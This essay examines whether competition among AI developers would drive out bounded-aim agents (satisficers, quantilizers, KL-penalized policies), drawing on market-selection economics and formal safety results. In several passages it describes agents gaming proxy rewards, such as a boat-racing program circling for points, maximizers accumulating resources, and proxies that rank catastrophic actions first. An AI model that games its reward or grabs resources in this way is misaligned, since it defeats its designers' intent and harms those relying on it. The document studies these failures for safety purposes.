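# Whether competition among AI developers and deployed agents would eliminate bounded-aim designs

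## What bounded aims and market selection mean

A bounded-aim design is a design for an AI agent that pursues its goal only up to a set level, stays within a set scope or limits how hard it optimizes, however capable it is. A maximizer picks whatever option scores highest on its objective. Some AI safety researchers favor bounded aims because they expect such agents to cause fewer unintended harms, but it is unclear whether these agents could survive market competition with maximizers.

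Suppose a manufacturer that buys cardboard boxes tries out two purchasing agents. One is instructed to find a reliable supplier at under €1 a box, and the other to make the cost of boxes as low as possible, with no stopping point. Both run on the same model, with the same tools and list of suppliers. Which would the firm still be using after a year of competition with other manufacturers?

The cost minimizer will probably look better on the invoices. It keeps looking after the capped agent stops at 95 cents, and may find 88. But invoices don't show every cost. The minimizer may have ordered five years' worth of boxes to get a volume discount, or held a supplier to a misprinted price and ended up in a dispute. The answer then depends on whether the firm notices those costs and charges them to the agent, and on how much seven cents a box matters to a company whose main expenses may lie elsewhere.

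### Stopping at good enough

The idea of an agent that stops at "good enough" comes from the study of human decisions. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, the economist Herbert Simon (1978) described a decision maker who forms an aspiration for how good an option should be and stops searching once they find one that meets it. He called this satisficing, and an agent that does it is a satisficer.

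*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1955) gives an example close to the purchasing case, in which someone selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price and anything above it as satisfactory. Simon raised the objection that $16,000 and $25,000 may both be very satisfactory, but a rational seller would prefer $25,000. He answered, among other replies, that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, and that extra money may lose its value to the seller quickly enough for a simple split between satisfactory and unsatisfactory to be a fair approximation.

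Both replies are weaker when the buyer is a firm with a software agent. The agent can collect and compare hundreds of quotes in an afternoon, and a firm that buys a million boxes values the last cent saved on each about as much as the first. The firm needs some other reason to want a ceiling, and for AI agents the main reason offered is safety.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual argument for bounded aims. Designers train or program an agent on a proxy objective, a measurable score that stands in for what they want. An agent that maximizes the score may do so in a way nobody intended, often through extreme or nonsensical actions. This failure is known as specification gaming. The paper proposes giving the agent a range of acceptable results instead of a score to maximize. In its example, an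 agent must buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges in any mix, for at most one euro apiece. Many plans meet that description, so the designer can steer the agent toward the more conservative ones.

Suppose a supplier's website mistakenly lists boxes at a hundredth of a cent each. The minimizer would pursue this offer because it is the cheapest available. The capped agent would gain nothing by pursuing it if it already had a quote of 95 cents. This protection is only partial, because a capped agent that found the misprint first would accept it like any other price under the ceiling.

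A similar argument applies to resources. An agent with an unlimited objective can nearly always do slightly better with more money, computing power or influence, so it has a standing reason to gather them. An agent with a ceiling on its objective has less reason to, at least once it has reached the ceiling. But an agent that tried to make *certain* of reaching its ceiling might still buy up a supplier to remove the last bit of doubt. Such an agent is maximizing a probability, which Simon's satisficer does not do, and designs differ in how well their formulas exclude this.

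### Limits that are not bounded aims

A weak model that searches for the cheapest box but misses a supplier charging 88 cents has an unlimited aim and limited capability. A strong model with a bounded aim could find that supplier but does not try, so both models may end up placing the same order. If a bounded agent runs on last year's model and loses customers, its maker cannot tell from the sales figures whether customers disliked the bounded aim or the older model.

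Limited computation is harder to separate from a bounded aim, partly because Simon introduced satisficing as a way of coping with limited computation. His broader subject was bounded rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the term now covers models of effective behavior that weaken or reject the idealized conditions of perfect rationality. People in these models settle for a good enough option because they cannot calculate which option is best. In a chess example from Simon's 1955 paper, sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about a septillion legal continuations. By looking only for clearly won positions, he cut the number worth examining to fewer than a hundred.

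In his lecture, Simon counted two methods as satisficing: finding the best answer in a simplified model of the world, and finding a satisfactory answer in a more realistic one. The difference matters for AI safety because an agent using the first method is still a maximizer, and it maximizes a crude proxy. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) makes a distinction that is more useful here. Its satisficing agent aims for a range of acceptable outcomes and behaves differently depending on whether it has reached that range, so it is doing more than approximating optimization with less computation.

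The distinction affects what competition can do. A limit that comes from computation loosens as computers improve. Simon expected business practice to change as better decision tools spread, and he pointed to American firms that seemed to hold smaller inventories once they had formal methods for calculating when and how much to reorder. A limit that somebody chose stays in place until someone changes the instruction or the training, so the agent with the €1 limit will still stop at €1 on hardware a thousand times faster.

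A bounded aim is also different from a decision to go slowly. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability, may postpone a release, spend longer on testing or keep a model in-house. Those choices affect when a product reaches customers, and a developer could release a maximizer late or an agent with a price ceiling early. Evidence about safety spending, slower development or withheld releases therefore applies to bounded designs only by analogy. The analogy has some merit because in each case a company gives up something that customers might pay for. But delay makes a product available later, while a ceiling reduces its performance on the task, and there is no particular reason to think the two put a company at an equal competitive disadvantage.

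### The market selection claim

The worry about competition is based on an old argument in economics. Profitable firms grow and unprofitable ones close, so eventually the surviving firms will be those that behave as though they were maximizing profit, whatever their managers intended. In *Market Competition and Selection*, a survey of the argument, Blume and Easley (2007) describe two ways losses could force firms out of business. A firm that pays for its operations out of past earnings eventually uses them up, and a firm that depends on investors can't raise more capital.

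Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) illustrates the process with thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads. Only one road has gasoline stations, so an observer who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be, even though no traveler planned anything or changed course. In 1953, Milton Friedman used the same reasoning to defend the assumption that firms maximize their returns. In a passage that Blume and Easley quote, he argued that natural selection helps to validate the assumption because maximizing returns sums up what a firm must do to survive.

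Alchian's own claim was weaker than that, and the difference matters for bounded designs. He wrote that a firm needs positive profit to survive, which it earns by doing better than its actual competitors, not a hypothetical ideal one. Similarly, the fastest runner in a race wins even if all the runners are loafing. On this view, a manufacturer that pays 95 cents a box is safe as long as its rivals pay about the same or it is better than they are at something else. According to Blume and Easley, Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that active competition would, in the long run, leave only firms that had almost or completely optimized. Later formal work on firms supports this claim under some conditions but not others.

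For AI agents, market selection means a change in the mix of designs because some gain customers, capital or copies faster than others. Even if markets selected strictly for profit-maximizing firms, those firms would not necessarily use maximizing agents. Alchian's process acts on the profits of whole companies, and a purchasing agent's aim is one small feature of a company. A profit-maximizing firm could still prefer the agent with the ceiling if the minimizer's disputes and odd bulk orders cost more than it saved. Dima and colleagues make the related point that a software system with a maximizing goal at the top may break its work into subtasks and give each a limited target.

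### How a bounded design could disappear

Alchian separated two processes that look much alike from outside. In one of them, firms stay as they are and the market changes the mix. In the other, firms change themselves, by copying whatever successful rivals seem to have in common or by trial and error. With AI agents there is also the customer, who can often alter the product after buying it. That gives three routes by which a bounded design might vanish:

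- **Its maker loses the market.** Manufacturers switch to the cost minimizer, the company behind the capped agent runs short of revenue, and it withdraws the product or closes.
- **Its maker retrains it.** The company sees customers leaving and changes the objective, so that the next version goes on searching below €1. The brand and most of the customers survive, and the bounded aim does not.
- **Its users modify or replace it.** A purchasing manager rewrites "under €1" as "as cheap as you can", or swaps the agent for one built in-house.

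Users can modify a bounded aim gradually. If the manager resets the ceiling every month to the lowest price obtained so far, each search is still bounded, but over a year the series comes close to minimizing cost. Simon noticed something similar in people, whose aspirations rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. He thought that in the long run this adjustment might even be equivalent to optimal choice, once the effort of searching is counted. A ceiling can also be too low to limit the search. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* examines a learning rule whose exploration does not settle when the satisfaction level is too high. A purchasing agent might likewise keep searching if no supplier can meet its ceiling.

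Each route needs a different remedy. Loyal customers could keep the maker of a capped agent in business, but they would help little if the maker had already retrained the agent to please everyone else.

Elimination is also a stronger outcome than decline. A design can fall from half of the market to a twentieth and stay there for decades, perhaps among hospitals or public agencies that care more about avoiding disputes than about small savings. Alchian's argument predicts which type of firm will prevail, but other types could still survive in small numbers. A small share may do little for safety, because the remaining bounded agents do nothing to restrain the maximizers around them. It does keep the design in use and preserve the knowledge of how to build it. In Alchian's story, some of the stranded travelers can drive again when the gasoline moves to another road. A bounded design that still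 has a few users could recover in the same way if customers or regulators changed what they reward.

### What would count as evidence

To show that makers of bounded agents lose the market, we would want several years of data on market share and customer retention for bounded agents and for maximizers of similar capability and price. A few cases would not be enough, because luck alone can keep some competitors going for a long time. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Similarly, we can infer little from one bounded product lasting for years, or another failing quickly, unless we also know how many such products started.

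Sales figures would not show that a developer had retrained an agent, because the product would keep selling. Detecting retraining would require developers' records of training objectives, or tests that give successive versions of an agent the same task and check whether it still stops at the ceiling. Attributing the change to competition would require further evidence, since a developer might drop a ceiling because it never worked properly. Interviews with developers could mislead. Alchian imagined a survey in which every businessman says, truthfully, that he does not adjust his labor force when wages rise, yet the average firm changes because higher-cost firms fail. Every developer could likewise report that it had left its agents' aims alone while bounded designs became less common. Modification by users would show up in the instructions and settings of deployed agents, which are mostly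 held by the companies that run them.

Hardly any study observes bounded-aim agents competing in a real market, so most of the evidence is indirect. Some of it concerns ordinary firms or cautious developers, but simulations are closer to the question. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) sets up an artificial market in which users adapt, agents compete, and the experimenter can track market share, retention and concentration. It also notes that applying standard economic ideas about dominance and entry to markets of AI agents "remains largely unexplored". In the simulated labor market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), clients weigh price against reputation when they hire an agent. Some agents are prompted to study their rivals and look for niches with less competition, while a control version uses a prompt with the same structure but without the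 detailed market advice. An experimenter could use a similar setup to test the first of the three routes fairly directly, by running agents that stop at a set target against otherwise equal agents that do not.

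## What selection among firms shows and which of its conditions AI markets meet

The same arithmetic describes market selection in a simulation and in a real industry. A design's share of the market in the next period is its present share times its growth factor, divided by the average growth factor of all the designs:

next share = present share × own growth factor ÷ average growth factor

A growth factor of 1.1 means that a design's sales grow by a tenth in the period. Biologists use the same formula for competing types of organism, so we can call the period a generation. For purchasing agents, a generation might be the time between rounds of contract renewals.

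Suppose capped purchasing agents and cost minimizers each start with half of the market. Over one generation, the minimizers' sales hold steady while the capped agents' sales fall by 5%. The average growth factor is 0.975, so the capped agents' share falls from 50% to 48.7%. Later generations are easier to track using odds, the capped agents' share divided by the minimizers' share, because the average cancels out. If a bounded design grows by a factor of (1 − s) relative to its rival, its odds are multiplied by (1 − s) every generation. A 1% share means odds of 1 to 99, so falling from equal shares to 1% takes n = ln 99 ÷ −ln(1 − s) generations.

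| Disadvantage per generation (s) | Generations to fall from 50% to 1% |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 457 |
| 5% | about 90 |
| 20% | about 21 |

Under this rule the share never reaches zero, so the design would disappear only if its maker withdrew it for another reason, such as revenue that no longer covered the cost of training the next version. The maker's sales could also grow for years while its share fell. For example, if sales of minimizers grow by 40% a generation and sales of capped agents by 33%, s is 5%.

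Economists have to justify the rule because market shares need not behave like population shares. Norman derives it for consumers' shares of total consumption, which requires logarithmic utility, among other assumptions.

### What the theory requires

Dividing by the average reflects Alchian's point that survival depends on doing better than actual competitors. Friedman's stronger claim holds only if s stays above zero for everything short of maximization.

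Friedman thought it did not matter why firms behaved as they did. The cause could be "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot" (quoted in *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*). Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked what conditions selection would need in order to favor maximizers. Selection can only build up behavior that persists, so random chance is a poor candidate for the cause. A firm that priced its goods well last year by luck has more capital this year, but it is no more likely than any other firm to price well again.

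Nelson and Winter (1982) also object, in *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, that the most profitable way of running a firm may change with market conditions. Their model avoids this problem, according to Blume and Easley's survey, because prices are fixed and every firm has the same technology. One type of firm is then the fittest in all circumstances and takes over.

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, let prices respond. In their basic model, each capitalist owns one firm, which buys inputs today and sells the output tomorrow. There is no capital market, so the firm can pay for inputs only out of its own past earnings. Doubling the inputs doubles the output, nothing is random, and everyone foresees prices correctly. Under these assumptions, a firm that maximizes profit drives out one that doesn't if three conditions hold. Their owners must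 be equally patient, the maximizer must never earn less on its capital, and it must keep earning more by at least some fixed proportion.

The owners' patience matters because a firm's growth depends on how much they reinvest. In the paper's numerical examples, owners reinvest a fixed fraction of revenue, and more patient owners reinvest more. Suppose a maximizer returns €1.10 for every euro and its owner reinvests 95% of that, while a rival returns €1.08 and its owner reinvests 97%. The maximizer's growth factor is 1.045 and the rival's is 1.048, so the less profitable firm slowly outgrows the maximizer.

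A firm that is the only producer of some good also survives in this model, whatever rule it follows. Consumers always need some of the good, so its price would rise without limit as supply ran out. A bounded agent would have some of this protection if certain buyers, perhaps hospitals with strict purchasing rules, could use nothing else.

The selection of maximizers does not guarantee efficiency, either. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, four firms turn the same input into two goods that people want in nearly fixed proportions. Two specialists each make almost nothing but one of the goods, and together they could outproduce the other two firms, whose output is somewhat more mixed. But a specialist with too much capital makes so much of its good that the price collapses and it takes a loss. In the next period the other specialist overproduces. If consumers are unwilling enough to substitute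 one good for the other, these swings drive out both specialists and leave only the inefficient firms. Likewise, a head-to-head test of AI agents may not predict the result of competition if the winner's success changes prices. A minimizer that saves 7 cents a box while few firms use it may save less once every manufacturer wants to buy from the same cheap supplier.

Blume and Easley then added outside investors. If all of them forecast returns correctly, they never fund an inferior firm, so there are none for selection to eliminate. If some investors are wrong, inferior firms can survive. In one example, one investor always expects the prices that would hold if everyone were rational. A second, mistaken investor keeps an eighth of his money in a technology that produces a fifth less than an available alternative. The first investor ends up with all the wealth only if he starts with more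 than 99.94% of it. Otherwise the mistaken investor can keep a large share indefinitely, and the inferior technology stays in use.

### Why profit maximizers may fail

Even in a market with no mistaken investors, a firm that maximizes profit can fail because its earnings are uncertain. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, model a firm with random earnings that fails when its cash runs out. They define profit as the expected present value of all the owner's withdrawals. To maximize it, the owner withdraws nothing while cash is below a certain level and withdraws any excess above that level. A larger reserve would make failure less likely, but the extra safety is worth less to the owner than the money. Because the reserve never grows past that level, a run of losses eventually uses it up, and the firm fails with probability 1.

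A firm is more likely to survive if its owner withdraws less. If earnings average m a year with variance v, and the owner withdraws a constant amount w a year that is smaller than m, a firm starting with cash y survives forever with probability 1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/v). With average annual earnings of €10 million, annual withdrawals of €6 million and a standard deviation of about €14 million (a variance of 200), the probability is about 86% for a firm starting with €50 million in cash and 98% for one starting with €100 million.

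Such owners can still raise money if their firms are more productive than investors require. Dutta and Radner show that if every new cohort of firms includes some of these owners, profit maximizers eventually become a negligible fraction of surviving firms. In the standard version of their model, Friedman's argument holds only if the most productive firm can be copied instantly and without limit. Software comes closer to meeting this condition than a factory does, but copying an agent does not copy the rest of the company.

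This result supports bounded designs only by analogy. The surviving firms in Dutta and Radner's model limit payments to their owners, which has little in common with an agent that stops searching at 95 cents. The model also concerns competition for capital, and their preliminary work on competition for customers suggested that it guaranteed neither the survival nor the failure of profit maximizers.

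Market power creates another exception. Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a firm with market power can give up some of its own profit in a way that reduces its profit-maximizing rivals' profits even more. This "spiteful" behavior can make it more likely to survive than they are. A large AI developer could do this by selling agents below cost, whether or not the agents had bounded aims.

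### What happens to actual firms

Productivity differs widely among firms in the same industry, whereas it should be about equal if selection quickly removed every firm that fell short of the best. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2011) reports that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes nearly twice as much from the same inputs as the plant at the 10th. This range stays wide even though individual plants move within it. About 60% to 80% of a plant's lead or shortfall carries over from one year to the next, and at 70%, only a sixth of a gap would remain after five years.

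One explanation is that markets select for profit, and productivity is only one influence on profit. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, tested this on plants making eleven products that differ little between makers, including cardboard boxes, white bread and ready-mixed concrete. Most earlier studies had measured productivity by revenue, which combines a plant's efficiency with the prices it can charge. For these products, American manufacturing censuses between 1977 and 1997 recorded physical quantities as well as revenue, which made it possible to separate efficiency from price and demand. Efficient plants tended to charge less, so the revenue figures hid part of their advantage. Efficiency and strong demand both helped plants survive, but differences in demand mattered more.

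Even among makers of cardboard boxes, customers kept some less efficient plants open, and AI customers might likewise keep a bounded agent on the market that cost slightly more.

But this depends on how easily customers can switch. In *Market Structure and Productivity*, Syverson (2004) compared local American markets for ready-mixed concrete, which is expensive to transport. Where plants were close together and builders had more choice, the least efficient plants tended to be absent and productivity varied less. Agents have no transport costs, although connecting a new one to a customer's systems may take weeks. I would therefore be wary of inferring from the wide productivity spread in manufacturing that inefficient firms survive as easily in software markets.

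Selection can also be slow, or favor the wrong firms. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes models by Carroll and Harrison, calibrated to a large body of evidence, in which the mix of competing organizations took a very long time to settle. Weaker strategies often survived if they had become well enough established early on. In another model, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, each firm has both skill and luck. If luck carries over between periods and is occasionally extreme, exceptional performance increasingly reflects luck, and selection can favor less skilled firms.

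### How far AI markets meet the conditions

This theory and evidence concerns firms' profits, and an agent's aim matters only through its effect on them, which can be tiny. Suppose a manufacturer with €40 million of capital buys a million boxes a year. Saving 7 cents on each box would add €70,000 a year to its profit, or 0.175% of its capital. If all of the saving went into growth, manufacturers using capped agents would have an s of roughly 0.175% a year and would take about 2,600 years to fall from half of the industry to 1%. A purchasing manager comparing the two agents sees a much larger difference, because 88 cents is about 7% less than 95. If competition eliminates the capped agent, it will probably be because managers like this one choose the other agent, long before the extra cost of boxes bankrupts any manufacturer.

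The table below therefore treats developers and agents separately. Its entries are judgments based on the theory, because researchers have hardly ever observed bounded agents competing in a real market. In the column on developers, the behavior under selection is a company's caution, such as a habit of long testing, which is only analogous to a bounded aim.

| Condition | AI developers | Deployed agents |
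|---|---|---|
| Heritable behavior | Partly: habits last, but managers can change them | Yes for copies; not reliably for new versions |
| Persistent differences | Uncertain: rivals learn and policies change | Uncertain: the aim may last, but the model beneath it changes |
| Growth tied to profit | Loosely, while investors cover losses | Indirectly, through customers' choices |
| No rescue by outside capital | No | No: a maker can subsidize an agent |
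| Stable environment | Mostly no | Varies with the task |
| Entry | Difficult at the frontier | Easy for agents built on existing models |

Agents differ most from firms in heritability. Nelson and Winter regarded firms as bundles of routines, and held that much of the knowledge in a routine is tacit, which makes it hard to copy perfectly. An agent's weights and instructions can be copied exactly, so every copy of the capped agent will have the €1 ceiling. But the developer can change the ceiling in training, so the next version may not have it. A firm's routines can change too, but seldom throughout the firm at once. Exact copying makes selection between existing designs more orderly, but retraining toward maximization may remove the bounded aim before selection has had much time to act.

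At an s of 5%, the disadvantage would have to last 90 generations, as the first table shows, and a developer may replace the model beneath the ceiling many times before then. The ceiling's success would partly depend on the model it is built into. Biologists say that a harmful trait "hitchhikes" when it spreads because it occurs alongside useful ones. Similarly, a ceiling built into the best available model could spread even if customers mildly disliked it, and a popular ceiling could disappear along with a poor model.

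A developer's growth depends on investors' expectations as well as current profit. A frontier developer can run at a loss as long as investors keep funding it, which is the situation Blume and Easley found most damaging to the selection argument. Outside money favors neither type of design in particular. It could keep a cautious company in business through years of weak sales, or pay for a rival to sell maximizers below cost until the cautious company gave up. The agents themselves raise no capital. A developer with other profitable products could keep selling a bounded agent at a loss, but it could also drop a profitable one to free up computing power for something better.

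The environment has to stay stable enough for the same design to keep winning. A purchasing agent's surroundings may be fairly steady for years, until a shortage makes reliable suppliers more valuable than cheap ones. If the capped agent's odds are multiplied by 0.95 in each of ten generations and by 1/0.95 in each of the next ten, they end up where they began. For developers, prices, regulations and technology change often enough that a ranking from a few years ago may be a poor guide to the next few. Instability does not always help bounded designs, because a change could as easily favor the minimizer, and a maker that has already closed cannot benefit when conditions improve.

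Entry matters because selection works only on the types that are present. If every developer offered capped agents, competition would not select against the cap until somebody built a minimizer. Among deployed agents, this gives capped designs little protection, because a firm with access to a general-purpose model can set up either type by writing different instructions.

The same ease of entry also keeps bounded designs from disappearing. Suppose that in every generation, after selection has acted, new agents replace 1% of the market and half of the newcomers are capped. The capped agents' share then settles at about 9% if s is 5%, and at a little over 2% if s is 20%. Frontier developers do not have the same steady supply of newcomers. Training a leading model costs so much that a cautious developer that closed might have no successor.

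## How satisficing, quantilizing and penalized agents limit optimization

The calculations so far assumed the size of a bounded design's disadvantage. The actual size depends partly on how the design limits optimization, and researchers have worked out several methods in enough detail to compare. An aspiration-based agent aims for a range of acceptable results. A quantilizer picks at random from the better options. A KL-penalized agent loses part of its score whenever its behavior departs from that of a reference model.

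### Aspiration-based agents

A satisficer's aspiration level does not determine which acceptable action it takes. If the agent stops at the first one it finds, its choice depends on the order of the search.

Dima and colleagues specify how the agent chooses as well as what it accepts. Their agent has a model of its environment and one or more measures of its results, such as total cost. Its target is a range for the *expected* total of each measure, so individual results may fall outside the range as long as the average falls inside. With a single measure, each step goes roughly as follows:

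1. For every available action, the agent works out which expected totals are still achievable after it.
2. It picks a candidate action by any criterion the designer likes.
3. If the candidate would take the expected total out of the range, the agent finds a counteracting action that errs in the other direction.
4. It chooses between the two at random, giving the candidate as much probability as the range allows.
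5. After acting, it works out what the remaining steps must deliver, and this becomes its new target.

Suppose a purchasing agent must place one order at an expected price of 94 to 96 cents a box. It considers an offer at 90 cents and offsets it with another at 100 cents. If it takes the cheaper offer with a probability of 60%, the expected price is 94 cents, although neither offer is in the range. To avoid such outcomes, the paper suggests favoring actions that keep the variance of the total low.

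The lower limit of 94 cents makes the agent turn down savings, which a purchasing manager would probably find perverse, but it also protects against a misprinted price. If the candidate were an offer at a hundredth of a cent, the agent could take it only 6% of the time without the average falling below 94 cents.

The designer can use the free choice in step 2 to apply safety criteria, such as favoring actions that resemble a default policy learned from people, or actions that avoid situations where a malfunctioning agent could cause disorder in its surroundings. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing these criteria, since that could have unintended consequences of its own. They suggest making safer actions more likely instead. They regard even random choice among adequate actions as a modest safeguard, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

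The algorithm guarantees that the agent meets any achievable target if its model of the environment is accurate and the environment is finite and never returns to an earlier state. It requires a moderate amount of computation. To find the achievable range for a single measure, however, the agent calculates the policies that minimize and maximize that measure. A developer that has built this agent has therefore built most of a maximizer, and could get one by moving the target to the top of the range.

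### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution D, which assigns a probability to each action. This might be the probability that a human would take the action, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. The agent ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution and samples an action from that fraction. With a human base distribution, it imitates humans at q = 1 and approaches an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action humans might take as q approaches zero.

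The safety argument rests on an inequality that Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states as a lemma. A quantilizer takes any action with a probability of at most D(a)/q, because discarding the rest of the distribution scales up what remains by a factor of 1/q. If c(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, it follows that

expected harm of the quantilizer = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a),

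where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking the action. The sum on the right is the expected harm of the base distribution. If human buyers cause an average of €50 in disputes per order, a 10% quantilizer causes at most €500 and a 1% quantilizer at most €5,000. These are loose limits, but they hold for kinds of harm that nobody thought to list.

Taylor also proved that quantilizing has the highest average proxy score of any selection method that never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. A rival can therefore get a higher average score only by exceeding that limit for some actions.

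The limit applies to a single decision and weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each decision separately. Over ten orders, a 10% quantilizer could make some sequence of purchases 10 billion times as likely as it is with human buyers. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, so planning ahead is not fundamentally harder for a quantilizer than for a maximizer.

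### KL-penalized policies

A policy gives the probability of each action. In KL-penalized training, the developer starts with the policy π₀ of a reference model and looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r] − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where r is the proxy reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖π₀) is the average of log(π/π₀) when actions follow π. It is zero if the policies match and grows as they separate. The solution is

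π*(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β) ÷ Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, substitute π* into the definition of the divergence and rearrange. The training objective turns out to equal β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

As β decreases, the agent moves from the reference model toward a maximizer. Unlike a quantilizer, it has no fixed limit on how much more likely an action can become than under the reference model. The factor exp(r/β) grows with the reward, so a high enough proxy score outweighs any penalty.

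The penalty has to apply to the policy as a whole. *When to use quantilization* warns about agents that score each action by its reward minus a penalty for being unusual, then take the highest-scoring action. Such an agent tends to settle on one action, which may carry unlimited hidden harm. The formula for π* avoids this because putting all the probability on one action raises the divergence.

Developers already often use this design to keep large language models close to their pretrained versions during reinforcement learning, according to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). Its commercial use shows that some limits on optimization are compatible with competition, though a developer can choose whatever β makes the product sell best.

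### Choosing among a thousand actions

Suppose an agent has 1,000 candidate actions, all equally likely under the base distribution, and the proxy measures their payoffs correctly. In one market, payoffs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. In another, they follow a Pareto distribution, where the minimum payoff is 1 and the chance that a payoff exceeds x is 1/x². Most Pareto payoffs are small, but a few are much larger.

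| Average payoff | Uniform | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Random action | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10% quantilizer | 0.95 | 6.3 |
| 1% quantilizer | 0.995 | 20 |
| Maximizer, 1,000 actions | 0.999 | 56 |
| Maximizer, 100,000 actions | 0.99999 | 560 |

In the uniform market, the 1% quantilizer samples actions with payoffs between 0.99 and 1, so it gives up about 0.4% of what the maximizer earns. In the Pareto market, the top 1% of actions start at a payoff of 10 and average 20, while the best action averages 56, so the quantilizer gives up nearly two-thirds. If sales grew in proportion to payoffs, the quantilizer's market share would take over a thousand generations to fall from 50% to 1% in the uniform market, and about five in the Pareto market.

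The competitive disadvantage a limit creates therefore depends on the tail of the payoffs, meaning how far the best options stand above the merely good ones. Prices for cardboard boxes probably have a short tail, since no supplier can sell far below cost for long. An agent that searches for new drugs or picks start-ups to invest in may face a much longer one. With a long tail, the gap between the maximizer and the quantilizer also grows with capability. If better hardware lets both agents consider 100,000 actions, the maximizer's average payoff rises tenfold, while the 1% quantilizer's stays at 20 unless its developer lowers q.

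Now suppose that one of the 1,000 actions is catastrophic and the proxy mistakenly ranks it first. The maximizer always takes it. The 1% quantilizer chooses at random among the top ten actions, so it takes the catastrophic one 10% of the time, which is 100 times its probability under the base distribution. Over 20 such choices, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 88%. Raising q to 10% reduces the risk to 1% per decision, but it lowers the payoff by less than a twentieth in the uniform market and by more than two-thirds in the Pareto market.

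A satisficer that examines the actions in random order and accepts anything in the top 1% behaves just like the 1% quantilizer. If it accepts anything in the top half, its risk drops to 0.2% and its average payoff in the uniform market drops to 0.75.

The KL-penalized agent is harder to set safely. In the uniform market, a β of 0.005 earns about as much as the 1% quantilizer and takes the top action about 18% of the time. In the Pareto market, with typically spaced payoffs, a β of 10 gives about the same rate, but halving β to 5 raises it to about 97%. A developer who doesn't know how large the proxy's errors can be has no obvious way to tell which setting is safe.

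### When a limit improves real performance

The catastrophe in this example did not reduce the bounded agents' measured performance, and avoiding it would have improved their true performance. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies when limiting optimization helps. The paper defines a reward as corrupt if the agent observes a different reward from the true one. Its examples include a boat-racing program that kept circling a lagoon to hit the same targets, collecting a high score while losing every race.

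They show that without any assumption about where the corruption lies, no agent can do well. Even the best agent's worst case is at least half as bad as the worst possible. They then assume that only a small share ε of states is corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that good states are plentiful (for example, on a reward scale from 0 to 1, at most half of all states have a true reward below 0.5).

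Their quantilizing agent first explores every state. It then picks at random from those whose observed reward is at least δ, and stays in the one it picked. In the worst case, all the corrupt states pass this test and are really worth nothing. Since at least a share 1 − δ of all states passes, the agent's average true reward is at least

δ × (1 − ε/(1 − δ)).

The best choice of δ is 1 − √ε. The agent's regret, the gap between its average true reward and the best possible, is then at most 1 − (1 − √ε)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, δ is about 0.97, the agent chooses among at least about 32 states, and its regret is at most about 0.06. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent's regret can be close to 1 under the same conditions.

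Randomness helps here because agents tend to find errors where they look hardest. Everitt and colleagues note that randomizing would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were scattered at random. They concede that, outside toy problems, agents can rarely stay in a rewarding state. Their general result doesn't assume that agents can stay, but its bound may be much weaker because an agent that has to travel between rewarding states spends little time in any one of them.

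The outcome also depends on what the agent randomizes over. In another of their examples, one action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. A soft-max policy, which the KL-penalized formula produces when the reference model gives every action the same probability, ends up in the corrupt state most of the time because so many actions lead there. A quantilizer that samples states picks each state half the time. In the thousand-action example, the catastrophe was a single action. If ten slightly different versions of it filled the top 1%, the 1% quantilizer would take one of them every time.

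Carey's analysis leads to a similar compromise between imitation and maximization. He divides true performance into the proxy score and an unmeasured remainder, and assumes that the human demonstrators lose at most k on the remainder on average. If the remainder can never be positive, a quantilizer's average true performance is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. With uniform payoffs and k = 0.001, this lower bound is 0.895 at q = 1%, peaks at about 0.955 near q = 4.5%, and falls to 0.94 at q = 10%.

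A quantilizer's guarantee depends on unmeasured effects being mostly harmful. When those effects can be arbitrarily good and losses are limited, either imitation or maximization has a better guarantee than anything in between. Much of the base distribution's value may then come from rare actions with great hidden benefits, which a quantilizer might discard. When unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

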